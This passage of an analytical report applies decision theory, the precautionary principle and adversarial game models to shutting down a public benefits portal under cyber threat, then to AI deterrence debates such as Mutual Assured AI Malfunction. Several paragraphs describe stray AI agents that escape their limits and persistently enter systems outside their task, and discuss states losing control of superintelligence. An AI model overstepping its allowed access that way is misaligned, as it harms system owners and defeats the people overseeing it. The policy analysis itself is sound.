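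A second rule, usually traced to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), minimises the largest regret. Regret is the difference between the result of the chosen action and that of the best action in the actual circumstances. If the low prior is right, her expected losses and costs total 0.51 million if she goes offline and 0.37 million if she chooses read-only mode, so going offline has a regret of 0.14 million. If the high prior is right, the totals are 0.82 million for going offline and 1.15 million for read-only mode, so read-only mode has a regret of 0.33 million. Going offline therefore has the smaller maximum regret.

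The remaining rule is to calculate each response's expected result under the least favourable prior probability in the range, then choose the response with the best such result. Here the least favourable prior is 0.05 for every response, and the best response is again to go offline.

| Response | Loss if a hostile operator is there | Largest regret | Expected loss under the least favourable prior |
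|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5.0 | 1.28 | 2.10 |
| Read-only mode | 2.6 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Offline for a day | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

All figures are in millions of euros and include the cost of the measure.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the least-favourable-probability rule its mathematical basis. They started from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People can win 100 dollars by naming the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. They typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know.

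No single probability can explain this. Someone who would rather bet on black from the known urn must think black is less than 50 per cent likely in the unknown urn. By the same reasoning, she must think red is less than 50 per cent likely too, but every ball is black or red, so the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Her choices make sense if she has a range in mind and judges each bet by its worst case. If she thinks the unknown urn holds between 30 and 70 black balls, either bet on it is worth 30 dollars on average in the worst case, against 50 for the known urn.

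Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences meet five conditions will choose exactly as if she had a set of priors and judged each option by the prior least favourable to it. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, says that a mixture of two equally good bets is never worse than either bet alone. This might appeal to someone betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with two colours in unknown proportions, because choosing the colour by tossing a fair coin gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn holds. The theorem doesn't establish that a sensible person must meet the conditions, or how wide the set of priors should be.

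### When the rules disagree

Suppose the alert comes on a day when thousands of claimants need to download proof of their benefits for their landlords. They can still do this in read-only mode, but going offline would now cost 1.2 million euros instead of 0.4 million. If a hostile operator is at work, the total loss would be 2.2 million offline and 2.6 million in read-only mode, so closing the portal is still the maximin choice.

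The other two rules now choose read-only mode. Its expected loss under the least favourable prior is 1.15 million, compared with 1.62 million for going offline. It also has no regret at either end of the range, because it is now the best response at both. Measuring regret against the three explanations instead of the two priors would not change the owner's choice in either this case or the earlier one.

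Maximin gives a different answer because it treats the hostile operator's presence as certain. If he is there, going offline is worthwhile, since it prevents an extra 1.5 million in losses for an extra 1.1 million in cost. But even under the cyber agency's prior, the probability that he is there is only 38 per cent, which is too low to justify the extra cost. Because maximin ignores probabilities, it would still recommend closing the portal if everyone agreed that hostile operators came on one morning in 10,000.

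The rules can be compared by the highest price at which each would still take the portal offline.

| Rule | Goes offline if the cost is below |
|---|---|
| Expected loss with the single prior of 0.02 | €0.46 million |
| Smallest maximum regret | €0.50 million |
| Least favourable prior | €0.73 million |
| Maximin | €1.60 million |

The regret rule is only slightly more cautious than her original calculation because it also counts a needless closure as a mistake. She pays more under the least-favourable-prior rule because it gives no weight to the possibility that her staff are right.

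Each of the more cautious rules can be manipulated. Maximin depends on how finely the owner divides the possibilities. If she separates a hostile operator who wants money from one who wants records, the worst case for read-only mode becomes the theft of records, and read-only mode would fail to prevent 90 per cent of that theft. Maximin would then justify paying up to 3.6 million to go offline, although she has learned nothing new. The least-favourable-prior rule depends on the top of the probability range. An official who wanted the portal closed could raise that limit from 0.05 to 0.10, and the rule would then justify paying up to 0.99 million.

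Some people would pay a million euros to close the portal even if they knew that the prior was exactly 0.02. They give bad outcomes more weight than the probabilities alone would justify, and their motive can't be ambiguity because the prior is known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this attitude, risk-avoidance, is a better foundation for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. When engineers narrow the range of possible priors, an owner who dislikes ambiguity can relax, but one who dislikes risk may still want the portal closed.

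### Doubts about doubt

Some economists and statisticians deny that doubtful probabilities call for special decision rules. Milton Friedman held that people can be treated as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Savage came to a similar view of statistics. In the later edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) listed minimax rules, which include maximin and the regret rule, among the "ill-founded" devices of statisticians who refused to use personal probabilities.

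Sunstein replies that a probability inferred from someone's choices isn't necessarily a good one. One could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but they would be a poor basis for traffic regulation. The reply seems right, but it is of limited practical use to the portal's owner because knowing that her probability is poor doesn't tell her which rule to use instead.

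A common approach is to treat every possibility as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. With three explanations, the owner's expected loss would be 2.0 million euros. If she listed criminals, states and lone hackers separately, she would have five explanations, three of them hostile, and the expected loss would rise to 3.2 million. Sunstein calls the principle arbitrary, and the example supports him because the expected loss depends on how she divides the explanations.

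Averaging the two priors is more defensible. It gives a prior of 0.0275 and an expected loss of 1.47 million, which is a reason to go offline. But equal weights are still a guess about whom to believe. If the agency had been right in most past disagreements, its figure should count for more.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have long had to act under this kind of doubt. The idea that they need not wait for proof entered German environmental law in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, known in English as the precautionary principle. Much of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where demands for proof of a link to lung disease delayed action until many people had been harmed.

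In its weak form, the precautionary principle holds only that uncertainty is no reason for inaction. The usual example is the 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty shall not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the risky activity. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists endorsed this form in the 1998 Wingspread Statement.

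Under the weak form, the lack of a confirmed attack is not enough to justify leaving the portal open. But the weak form doesn't help the owner choose between read-only mode and closure, and she still needs her figures to judge what is "cost-effective".

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires the portal's owner to prove that an action is harmless before she takes it. Nobody can prove that software exposed to the internet is safe, so she would have to close the portal. But closing it might also do serious harm, since a claimant could lose their home. She can't prove that closing the portal is harmless, so she may not close it either.

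Sunstein's best-known objection to the precautionary principle, developed in *Laws of Fear* (2005) and elsewhere, is that restrictions carry risks of their own, so a rule against all serious risks forbids both acting and not acting. He thinks people overlook this contradiction because they tend to look at one danger at a time. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* presents the objection as a dilemma in which the principle's weak form is true but trivial and its strong form is incoherent.

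One common answer is to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that nobody should take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe", and most defenders of the principle agree. The requirement excludes fantasies, but Steel points out that it doesn't remove the contradiction. A claimant could realistically lose their home if the portal closed, so that harm would pass the same test as the harm from leaving it open.

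### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by limiting it. He asked readers to imagine two options. With A, you either receive 100 dollars or are shot. With B, you either receive 50 dollars or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, B is plainly the better choice, and maximin selects it.

Gardiner adapted his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets them out, the decision-maker should follow maximin when she has no reliable probabilities, cares relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, faces unacceptable outcomes if she chooses otherwise, and is considering only realistic threats. Gardiner thought climate change met these conditions.

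The portal fails at least two of these conditions. Its owner cares a lot about what her claimants would lose in a closure, and a loss of 5 million euros is bad but not unacceptable in the way being shot is. She also has a usable range of probabilities. A water company that can disconnect remote access to its pumps for a night, while engineers work them by hand, comes much closer to meeting the conditions. It gives up little by disconnecting, and someone who took control of the pumps could poison a town.

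Critics accept that maximin works in such cases but consider this a minor achievement. Sunstein says a society should obviously remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe if it can do so while giving up almost nothing. Steel adds that several rules which usually conflict with maximin agree with it under Gardiner's conditions, so the easy cases don't show which rule to follow in harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions about the core cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation capture them better.

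Supporters of the principle also disagree about which rule it stands for. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, be unnecessary or do nothing. The chemical would do 5 units of harm to animals that drink the water, and the lake's death would do 12. The worst result of adding it is a dead lake and sick animals, or 17 units, so the maximin choice is to leave the lake alone. But the largest regret from adding it is 5 and the largest from not adding it is 7, so the choice under the regret rule is to add it. Hansson sided with maximin. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred the regret rule because it gives some weight to the benefits that a precaution sacrifices.

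Sunstein's own proposal keeps part of Gardiner's idea. A regulator without probabilities should still ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what would be lost by avoiding it. Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5 and another 15 or −6. A regulator following maximin chooses the first to avoid the −6. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is someone's life, but much less so if it is a small sum of money. Asking these questions is a rough comparison of costs and benefits, which is probably as much as someone running a public service can get from maximin.

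### Steel's test of consistency

Steel keeps the principle for the hard cases and tries to remove the contradiction. In his account, anyone applying the principle has to specify how much evidence is needed, what kind of harm counts and what precaution follows. He calls each set of choices a version of the principle. A precaution must also be proportionate, which he defines as consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the version used to justify it does not also recommend against it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

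If the owner's version required her to restrict anything that might cause a person serious harm, it would fail the test of consistency, because it would count equally against closing the portal. A better version might require a restriction when there is at least a 5 per cent chance of losses above a million euros. Even with her staff's low prior, the probability of a hostile operator is 5.7 per cent, so this version justifies restricting the portal. It also allows her to close the portal, as long as the chance that closing it would cause losses above a million euros is less than 5 per cent.

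The test of efficiency would then favour read-only mode, which is cheaper. But if her version required preventing at least three quarters of the loss, only going offline would qualify. Steel wants the particulars of each case to guide how the blanks are filled in, and he rules out versions that let uncertainty cause paralysis. Within those limits, an official could still choose the threshold that produces the answer she wanted.

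Consistency limits which measures the precautionary principle can justify, particularly measures against an enemy. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle can recommend a pre-emptive war without also recommending against it, a government can't defend that war as a precaution.

### The European tests

The EU has turned the principle into administrative practice. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) says that officials may invoke it after they have identified a possible harm and carried out as complete a scientific evaluation as they can, if the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain. They may then decide to do nothing, to pay for research, to warn the public or to impose a restriction. A restriction should be:

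- proportionate to the level of protection that society has chosen
- applied without discrimination between comparable cases
- consistent with measures already taken in similar circumstances
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting
- open to review as the evidence improves
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence

The Commission wrote these tests for the environment and for human, animal and plant health, so they did not govern its decision to take applications offline after the October 2026 intrusion, but they are still a useful check on such decisions. Proportionality, for instance, requires officials to consider less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection. Read-only mode would be such a measure if any hostile operator at the portal was after money, but not if the operator was after the records.

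Under the review test, a restriction has no fixed end date and may stay in place while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is still too high for society to accept. By itself, this rule would let an official keep a service closed by avoiding further research. The Commission therefore expects research to continue, and says of food safety measures under world trade rules that a lack of money or political priority does not excuse excessive delay.

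The EU does not go as far as the Wingspread position on the burden of proof. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that their products are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers or public authorities must show the danger. A precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer, but EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, says that the shift must be decided case by case and can't be extended to all products.

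European courts have given officials wide freedom to act before they have proof. In March 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because of a suspected link between BSE, a cattle disease, and a fatal brain disease in people. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998 and held that the EU's institutions need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. In 2002 the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, despite a challenge from its maker, Pfizer, but said that a precaution can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk.

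The same court ruled against the Commission that year in *Artegodan*, a case about slimming drugs that the Commission had ordered off the market. The judges called precaution a general principle of EU law but found no new evidence that justified withdrawing the drugs. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 on the separate ground that the Commission lacked the power to act.

When the law gives the institutions broad discretion, the courts check only whether they made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded them. An official who records her evidence and reasons will usually satisfy the courts, even if the danger turns out not to exist. The courts are judging whether the decision was lawful, so a closure could pass their review and still do far more harm than it prevented.

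### Applying the principle to AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They concede that nobody knows how likely extinction is and that many experts who worry about it don't think it probable. But they think this uncertainty is a poor reason to wait, because the harm would be so large and permanent.

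Both halves of the argument have a weak point. Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, and in 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. The claim that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero" is too weak to justify a restriction, because so many risks are non-zero, including the risk that restricting AI would prevent the discovery of a life-saving drug. Druzin and colleagues have better evidence in a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A survey of opinion can't establish the probability, but it is some evidence that the threat is realistic, which is what Gardiner's conditions require.

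Sunstein, writing a few months earlier, is more doubtful about strong restrictions. Eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate what he expects to be extraordinary gains in health, safety and income, so Gardiner's condition that little is lost does not hold. He also notes that earlier writers' model cases for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date as examples. Regulators who followed those writers would have given up large benefits to avoid disasters that have mostly not happened.

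Sunstein doesn't think that experience with past technologies proves AI safe. Keynes had already ridiculed treating the present as a reliable guide to an unknown future. Sunstein also accepts that break-even analysis fails when the possible losses include human extinction and the possible gains are also vast. He leaves the problem open and asks decision theorists for help.

These arguments concern AI as a whole and are hard to apply to a decision about one model or service. A very low probability might be enough to justify a restriction if the threat is extinction, but not if it is a stolen database. When a developer limits a model because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, the weak form of the principle supports acting without waiting for proof. The developer still needs the cost-loss rule to decide whether the limit is worthwhile.

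## Allowing for an adversary who reacts

The probability of an attack on the portal depends partly on how its owner responds to alarms, because an attacker can learn her response and plan around it. The chance of frost, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether a grower lights her heaters. If the owner closes the portal after every burst of probing, anyone who wants it closed only has to send a burst. If she never closes it, an attacker who sets off the alarm has little to lose.

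Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called ignoring this difference the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Someone without an umbrella can decide whether to go out by estimating the chance of rain. A driver deciding whether to speed faces a rational opponent, because the police choose where to patrol partly by where they expect people to speed. Similarly, a prior based on the portal's history is reliable only while the owner's rule and attackers' knowledge of it stay the same.

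### Estimates that attackers can use

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. It multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and the damage if it does. In 2010, Ezell and colleagues argued that the probabilities of terrorist attacks did not differ fundamentally from those of natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that they do differ, because terrorists do their own research and may act on the defender's findings.

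Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and an attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, so he chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. An attacker with less confidence in his own judgement might instead choose whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. Their ranking would then come true even if they had drawn it up at random.

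Another of Brown and Cox's examples shows that keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. A terrorist can attack one of two ports, using plan A for the first or plan B for the second. Everyone knows that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port well, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or both ports less well, which would cut the deaths at either to 200,000. If the attacker knows no more than the defender, he will choose plan B. Protecting only the second port would then save an average of 540,000 lives, against 480,000 for protecting both.

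But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. He will use B if it works, which has a 60 per cent chance, and A otherwise. Protecting B alone still saves 540,000 lives on average, but protecting both now saves 576,000. The attacker's ability to find this out has changed the defender's best choice, even though the defender has no new information.

Records of past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox invented a set of records with three rows, in which the defender sees only the first row, while the attackers know the other two.

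| Attackers | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A's overall success rate, in the first row, is about four times as high as type B's only because the elite attackers nearly always used type A. A defender who relied on the first row would strengthen defences against type A. If that pushed attackers to type B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

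These examples prove that the standard method can give bad advice, but they use invented numbers, so they can't show how often it does. Defenders of the method answered that intelligence analysts could take terrorists' knowledge into account when estimating probabilities. Brown and Cox thought this might be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

Their own advice is to list the probabilities that could result from what the attacker might know, then apply the least-favourable-prior rule to that range. They also point out that a well-informed attacker can be less dangerous. If the terrorist could research both ports, there would be a 28 per cent chance that he found neither plan would work and gave up. An owner who has fixed a weakness may therefore benefit from letting attackers find out.

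### A game of real attacks and feints

In the portal example, the attacker's choices and the owner's depend on each other. Suppose one hostile operator can set off the owner's alarm in two ways. He can launch a real attack, which costs him 2.05 million euros, or a feint (a burst of harmless probing meant to provoke a shutdown), which costs 0.05 million. He values every euro the owner loses as a euro gained. That might describe a state that wants to disrupt a rival's public services, but not a thief, who gains nothing from a closed portal.

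The owner sees the same alarm either way and must decide whether to take the portal offline for the day. A real attack costs her 5 million if the portal is open. If it is offline, she pays 0.4 million for the closure and still loses 1 million to the attack, since going offline prevents only 80 per cent of the damage.

| | Portal stays open | Portal goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Owner loses 5.0, attacker gains 2.95 | Owner loses 1.4, attacker loses 0.65 |
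| Feint | Owner loses nothing, attacker loses 0.05 | Owner loses 0.4, attacker gains 0.35 |

All figures are in millions of euros, and the attacker's include what he spent.

In an equilibrium, where neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone, both must be unpredictable. If she always goes offline, he will only feint. If he only feints, she should stay open, but then he will attack for real, and she should go offline again.

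Let q be the share of alarms that are real. On average, the owner loses 5q if she stays open and 0.4 + q if she goes offline. These losses are equal when q is 0.10. If q were higher, she would always go offline, so the adversary would do better to feint. If q were lower, she would always stay open, so he would do better to attack.

Let r be the probability that the owner goes offline. A real attack brings the adversary 2.95 − 3.6r on average, and a feint brings him 0.4r − 0.05. These are equal when r is 0.75. In equilibrium, 10 per cent of alarms are real and the owner goes offline after 75 per cent of them. Each alarm costs her an average of 0.50 million and brings him 0.25 million.

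The 10 per cent equals her action threshold for going offline because the attacker has to keep the probability of an attack there to stop her from settling on one response. Her threshold therefore determines that probability, whereas in a storm she only uses it to decide how to respond to a probability that already exists.

She could be unpredictable without tossing a coin by basing her decisions on evidence that the attacker can't see, provided that he expects a closure three times in four. But she can't judge her rule by how often closures prove unnecessary. An auditor who found that 90 per cent of closures had followed feints might tell her to close less often, and if she did, the attacker would respond with more real attacks.

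### Changing the costs

Suppose the owner halves the cost of a shutdown to 0.2 million, perhaps by keeping a telephone service ready. In equilibrium she still closes the portal after 75 per cent of alarms, but now only 5 per cent of alarms are real. The attacker has to attack less often to keep her indifferent between closing the portal and leaving it open, because a shutdown is now worthwhile at a lower probability of attack.

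If a feint costs more, her behaviour changes instead of his. At 0.25 million, the share of real attacks stays at 10 per cent, but she goes offline after 80 per cent of alarms because feints now need a better chance of success to be worth staging. Tsebelis described the general result that when neither side can settle on a single choice, a change in one player's costs changes the other player's strategy.

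| | Alarms that are real | Alarms after which she goes offline | Her average loss (€ million) | His average gain (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 10% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shutdown costs 0.2 million | 5% | 75% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Feint costs 0.25 million | 10% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Read-only mode also available | 20% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Making feints slightly more expensive does not reduce her average loss per alarm. But if a feint cost more than about 0.33 million, or a shutdown cost less than about 0.07 million, the adversary would gain nothing from either kind of alarm and would leave the portal alone.

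In the last row of the table, adding a read-only mode raises her average loss to 0.60 million, even though the mode costs 0.1 million and prevents half the loss. An extra option couldn't hurt her against a storm, but the attacker would react to this one. She would use it after two thirds of alarms, because it is a sensible response when she is in doubt. Since it stops only half of the damage, he would make twice as many of his alarms real. She would be better off if the portal had no such mode, or if she could convince him that she would never use it.

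A promise could help her in the original game too. If she committed to going offline after slightly more than 75 per cent of alarms, he would do best to feint every time, and her average loss would fall to about 0.30 million. But the promise would be hard to keep, because once every alarm is a feint, she will want to stay open.

### When the attacker's aims are in doubt

The game assumes that the owner and the attacker know each other's costs and aims. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) criticised such assumptions in game theory as strict and unrealistic. As an alternative, *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combined game theory with statistical risk analysis to advise one side of a contest about an opponent it doesn't fully understand.

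The defender sets out the attacker's decision as he sees it, including his options, what he wants and how likely he thinks each result is. She doesn't know these things, so she gives each a range of possible values with probabilities. She then works out his best choice for many random combinations of these values. The share of combinations in which he attacks is her probability of an attack, and she uses it to choose the response with the best expected result.

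In the portal game, the attacker does better with a real attack than a feint only if he thinks the chance of a closure is below 75 per cent. Suppose the owner thinks it 70 per cent likely that he expects her to close the portal after every alarm, and 30 per cent likely that he expects her to close it after half of them. He would feint in the first case and attack in the second. She therefore puts the chance of a real attack at 30 per cent, well above her threshold, and closes the portal. If she had thought the second belief only 5 per cent likely, she would have kept it open. Unlike the equilibrium, this method gives her a definite answer, but that answer is no more reliable than her guess about what he expects.

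In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that such an analysis has to cover. Chance can affect the result even after both sides have chosen. The defender may not know facts about her opponent, such as what he wants and what he can do. She also may not know how he makes decisions. He might calculate an equilibrium, copy what worked last time or choose at random, and a model that gets this wrong will mislead her even if its estimates of his costs are right.

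Adversarial risk analysis addresses the complaint that the standard method leaves out the attacker's decision, but it only partly addresses Brown and Cox's other complaint, that the attacker may know things the defender doesn't. The defender can allow for things she knows she is unsure of, such as whether a certain flaw is exploitable, but not for a flaw she has never thought of.

### An agent that isn't playing

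The equilibrium depends on the attacker responding to incentives. An out-of-scope agent that enters the portal while doing another task gains nothing from a shutdown and has no reason to keep the owner in doubt. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) similarly treats unintentional threats as chance events and adversarial threats as someone's decision. The probability of an out-of-scope agent entering is more like that of a storm, since it depends on how many agents people run and how often those agents escape their limits.

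Such an agent may still react to her. It might give up at a locked page or look for another way in. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion pursued a goal with great persistence. But changing how often the portal closes won't change how often such agents arrive.

Stray agents also change the best strategies for her and the hostile operator. Suppose they cause a fifth of her alarms, and each would cost an average of 1 million euros if she did nothing. They give her more reason to go offline, so the operator has to cut his share of real attacks from 10 to 7.5 per cent to keep her unsure whether to do so. If stray agents caused more than half of her alarms, she should go offline every time, even if all the rest were feints, and the operator would then only feint.

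An owner who wrongly assumes that every alarm comes from a calculating enemy will estimate that 10 per cent of alarms signal real danger, however many agents are loose. She will also waste effort on threats and promises that no agent will notice. An agent's developer might notice them, which is a reason to make developers bear some of the cost.

### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Closing the portal works whoever the attacker is, but governments also try to prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate, which requires knowing whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of who attacked. The signal represents the investigators' evidence, such as the systems attacked, the location of the servers and the style of the code. It may point to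 the wrong culprit, miss an attack or appear when nobody attacked.

At most one attacker at a time has an opportunity to attack. An attacker gains something by attacking but loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. The defender gains y, which is less than 1, by retaliating against the guilty one, and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent suspect. She therefore retaliates only if the probability that a suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, she has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

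The main result is that attackers can hide behind one another. Suppose two states attack equally often, and a certain signal is equally likely to follow an attack by either. When the signal appears, each state is 50 per cent likely to be guilty. If one of them triples its attacks, the probability that the other is guilty falls to 25 per cent. The second state then has less reason to fear retaliation, so it attacks more as well. Deterring one state at a time can therefore fail, because a state that the defender ignores becomes more aggressive, which makes the others less suspect.

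Attackers appear to understand this. American authorities said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues conclude that others are especially likely to imitate states that have a reputation for hacking or whose attacks are easy to recognise. Stray AI agents could provide similar cover, since a hostile operator has less to fear if investigators think a stray agent may have been responsible.

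In the model, better attribution doesn't always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks if investigators can identify the culprits as well as before. But detecting attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken deterrence, because it spreads suspicion over more suspects until the defender isn't sure enough of any one suspect's guilt to retaliate.

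Even a clue that proves who attacked can lead to more attacks. In one example, a defender faces a single suspect and retaliates only if she is at least 50 per cent sure he attacked. She sees a suspicious signal after three quarters of attacks, and a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. In equilibrium the suspect attacks at 25 per cent of his opportunities. Then the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only this suspect uses, and finds it after a quarter of his attacks. When the code is missing, she now treats the suspicious signal as weaker evidence and retaliates less often. The suspect responds by attacking at 33 per cent of his opportunities. As in the feint game, the attack rate settles where the defender is indifferent between her responses.

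A defender does better if she can commit in advance to when she will retaliate. In another example, the attacker strikes at every opportunity if the defender decides after the fact, but at only a quarter of them if she can commit. Her best policy is to retaliate more often after the strongest signal and never after the weaker one, because once her threat has deterred most attacks, the weaker signal is probably a false alarm. The three researchers had already given policymakers this advice in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019). They also found that giving the defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence because she is tempted to use it when she is unsure, which is also why read-only mode hurts the portal's owner.

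The model assumes that attackers know, at least roughly, how good the defender's detection is. It also treats attackers and defenders as separate players, so a state that suffers retaliation by mistake can't strike back, which leaves out the most dangerous result of a wrong attribution. The historical cases in the paper illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its strength. In one case, in 1998, the Pentagon blamed Iraq for attacks on military computers, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

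### The security dilemma

When a state takes precautions, other states may see it as the threat. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Those states respond by arming, and the first state ends up no safer. Ben Buchanan later applied the idea to hacking, where a state that breaks into a rival's networks only to get warning of an attack looks just like one preparing an attack.

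Uncertainty about intent makes the dilemma worse. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, notes that states often find new allies, build up arms or strike first when they come to see another state as hostile. But he argues that even statements that carry no penalty in themselves can change how an adversary judges a state's intentions. A threat may drive its target to arm or find allies, so a state has some reason not to make threats it doesn't mean.

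Advanced AI could create a severe form of this dilemma. If a government believed that a rival was about to build a system powerful enough to dominate it, the government might launch a preventive attack to stop that future danger. It would be acting on a forecast of what the rival could build and a guess about what the rival would do with it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states are already close to such a situation. The three expect that if a state tried to dominate the world through superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work), its rivals would sabotage the project. Rivals would have reason to do so whether they feared that the state would control the AI or lose control of it. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a model's training to bombing a data centre.

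Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat is supposed to stop states from making the attempt. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the main criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China seemed only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did AI research without human help, a stage they call "intelligence recursion". They propose making this stage a red line, a point at which sabotage would be justified. David Abecassis objected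 that it might last only days or weeks, too short for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier red line if necessary.

Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues also object that the threat may not deter. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn its rivals. In effect, they partly concede the point, since delaying a project is less than deterring it. The threat would deter more reliably if sabotage cost the state more than its project, but a harsher attack would also be more likely to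 start a war.

Rehman's group and Jason Ross Arnold also worried about states acting too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. The race does create the danger, but a doctrine that permits sabotage could still make it worse. Under the cost-loss rule, weaker evidence is enough to justify sabotage when it takes fewer resources and is easier to deny, so it will more often hit projects that were no threat. The case for MAIM therefore depends heavily on the inspections and agreed limits that are supposed to accompany it, which rivals would have to accept while threatening each other.

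Wildeford and Delaney noted that the victim might not know who had sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this unimportant, since MAIM works by disabling a dangerous project and doesn't need retaliation. Like closing the portal, it works without attribution. But the victim may want to retaliate anyway, and it could blame the wrong country.

### Promising restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja also hold that no state could trust a rival's promise not to use superintelligence against it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think building such trust is worth more effort. They ask how the United States, which they think might acquire powerful AI well before other countries, could convince adversaries that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival. They argue that reassurance would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely.

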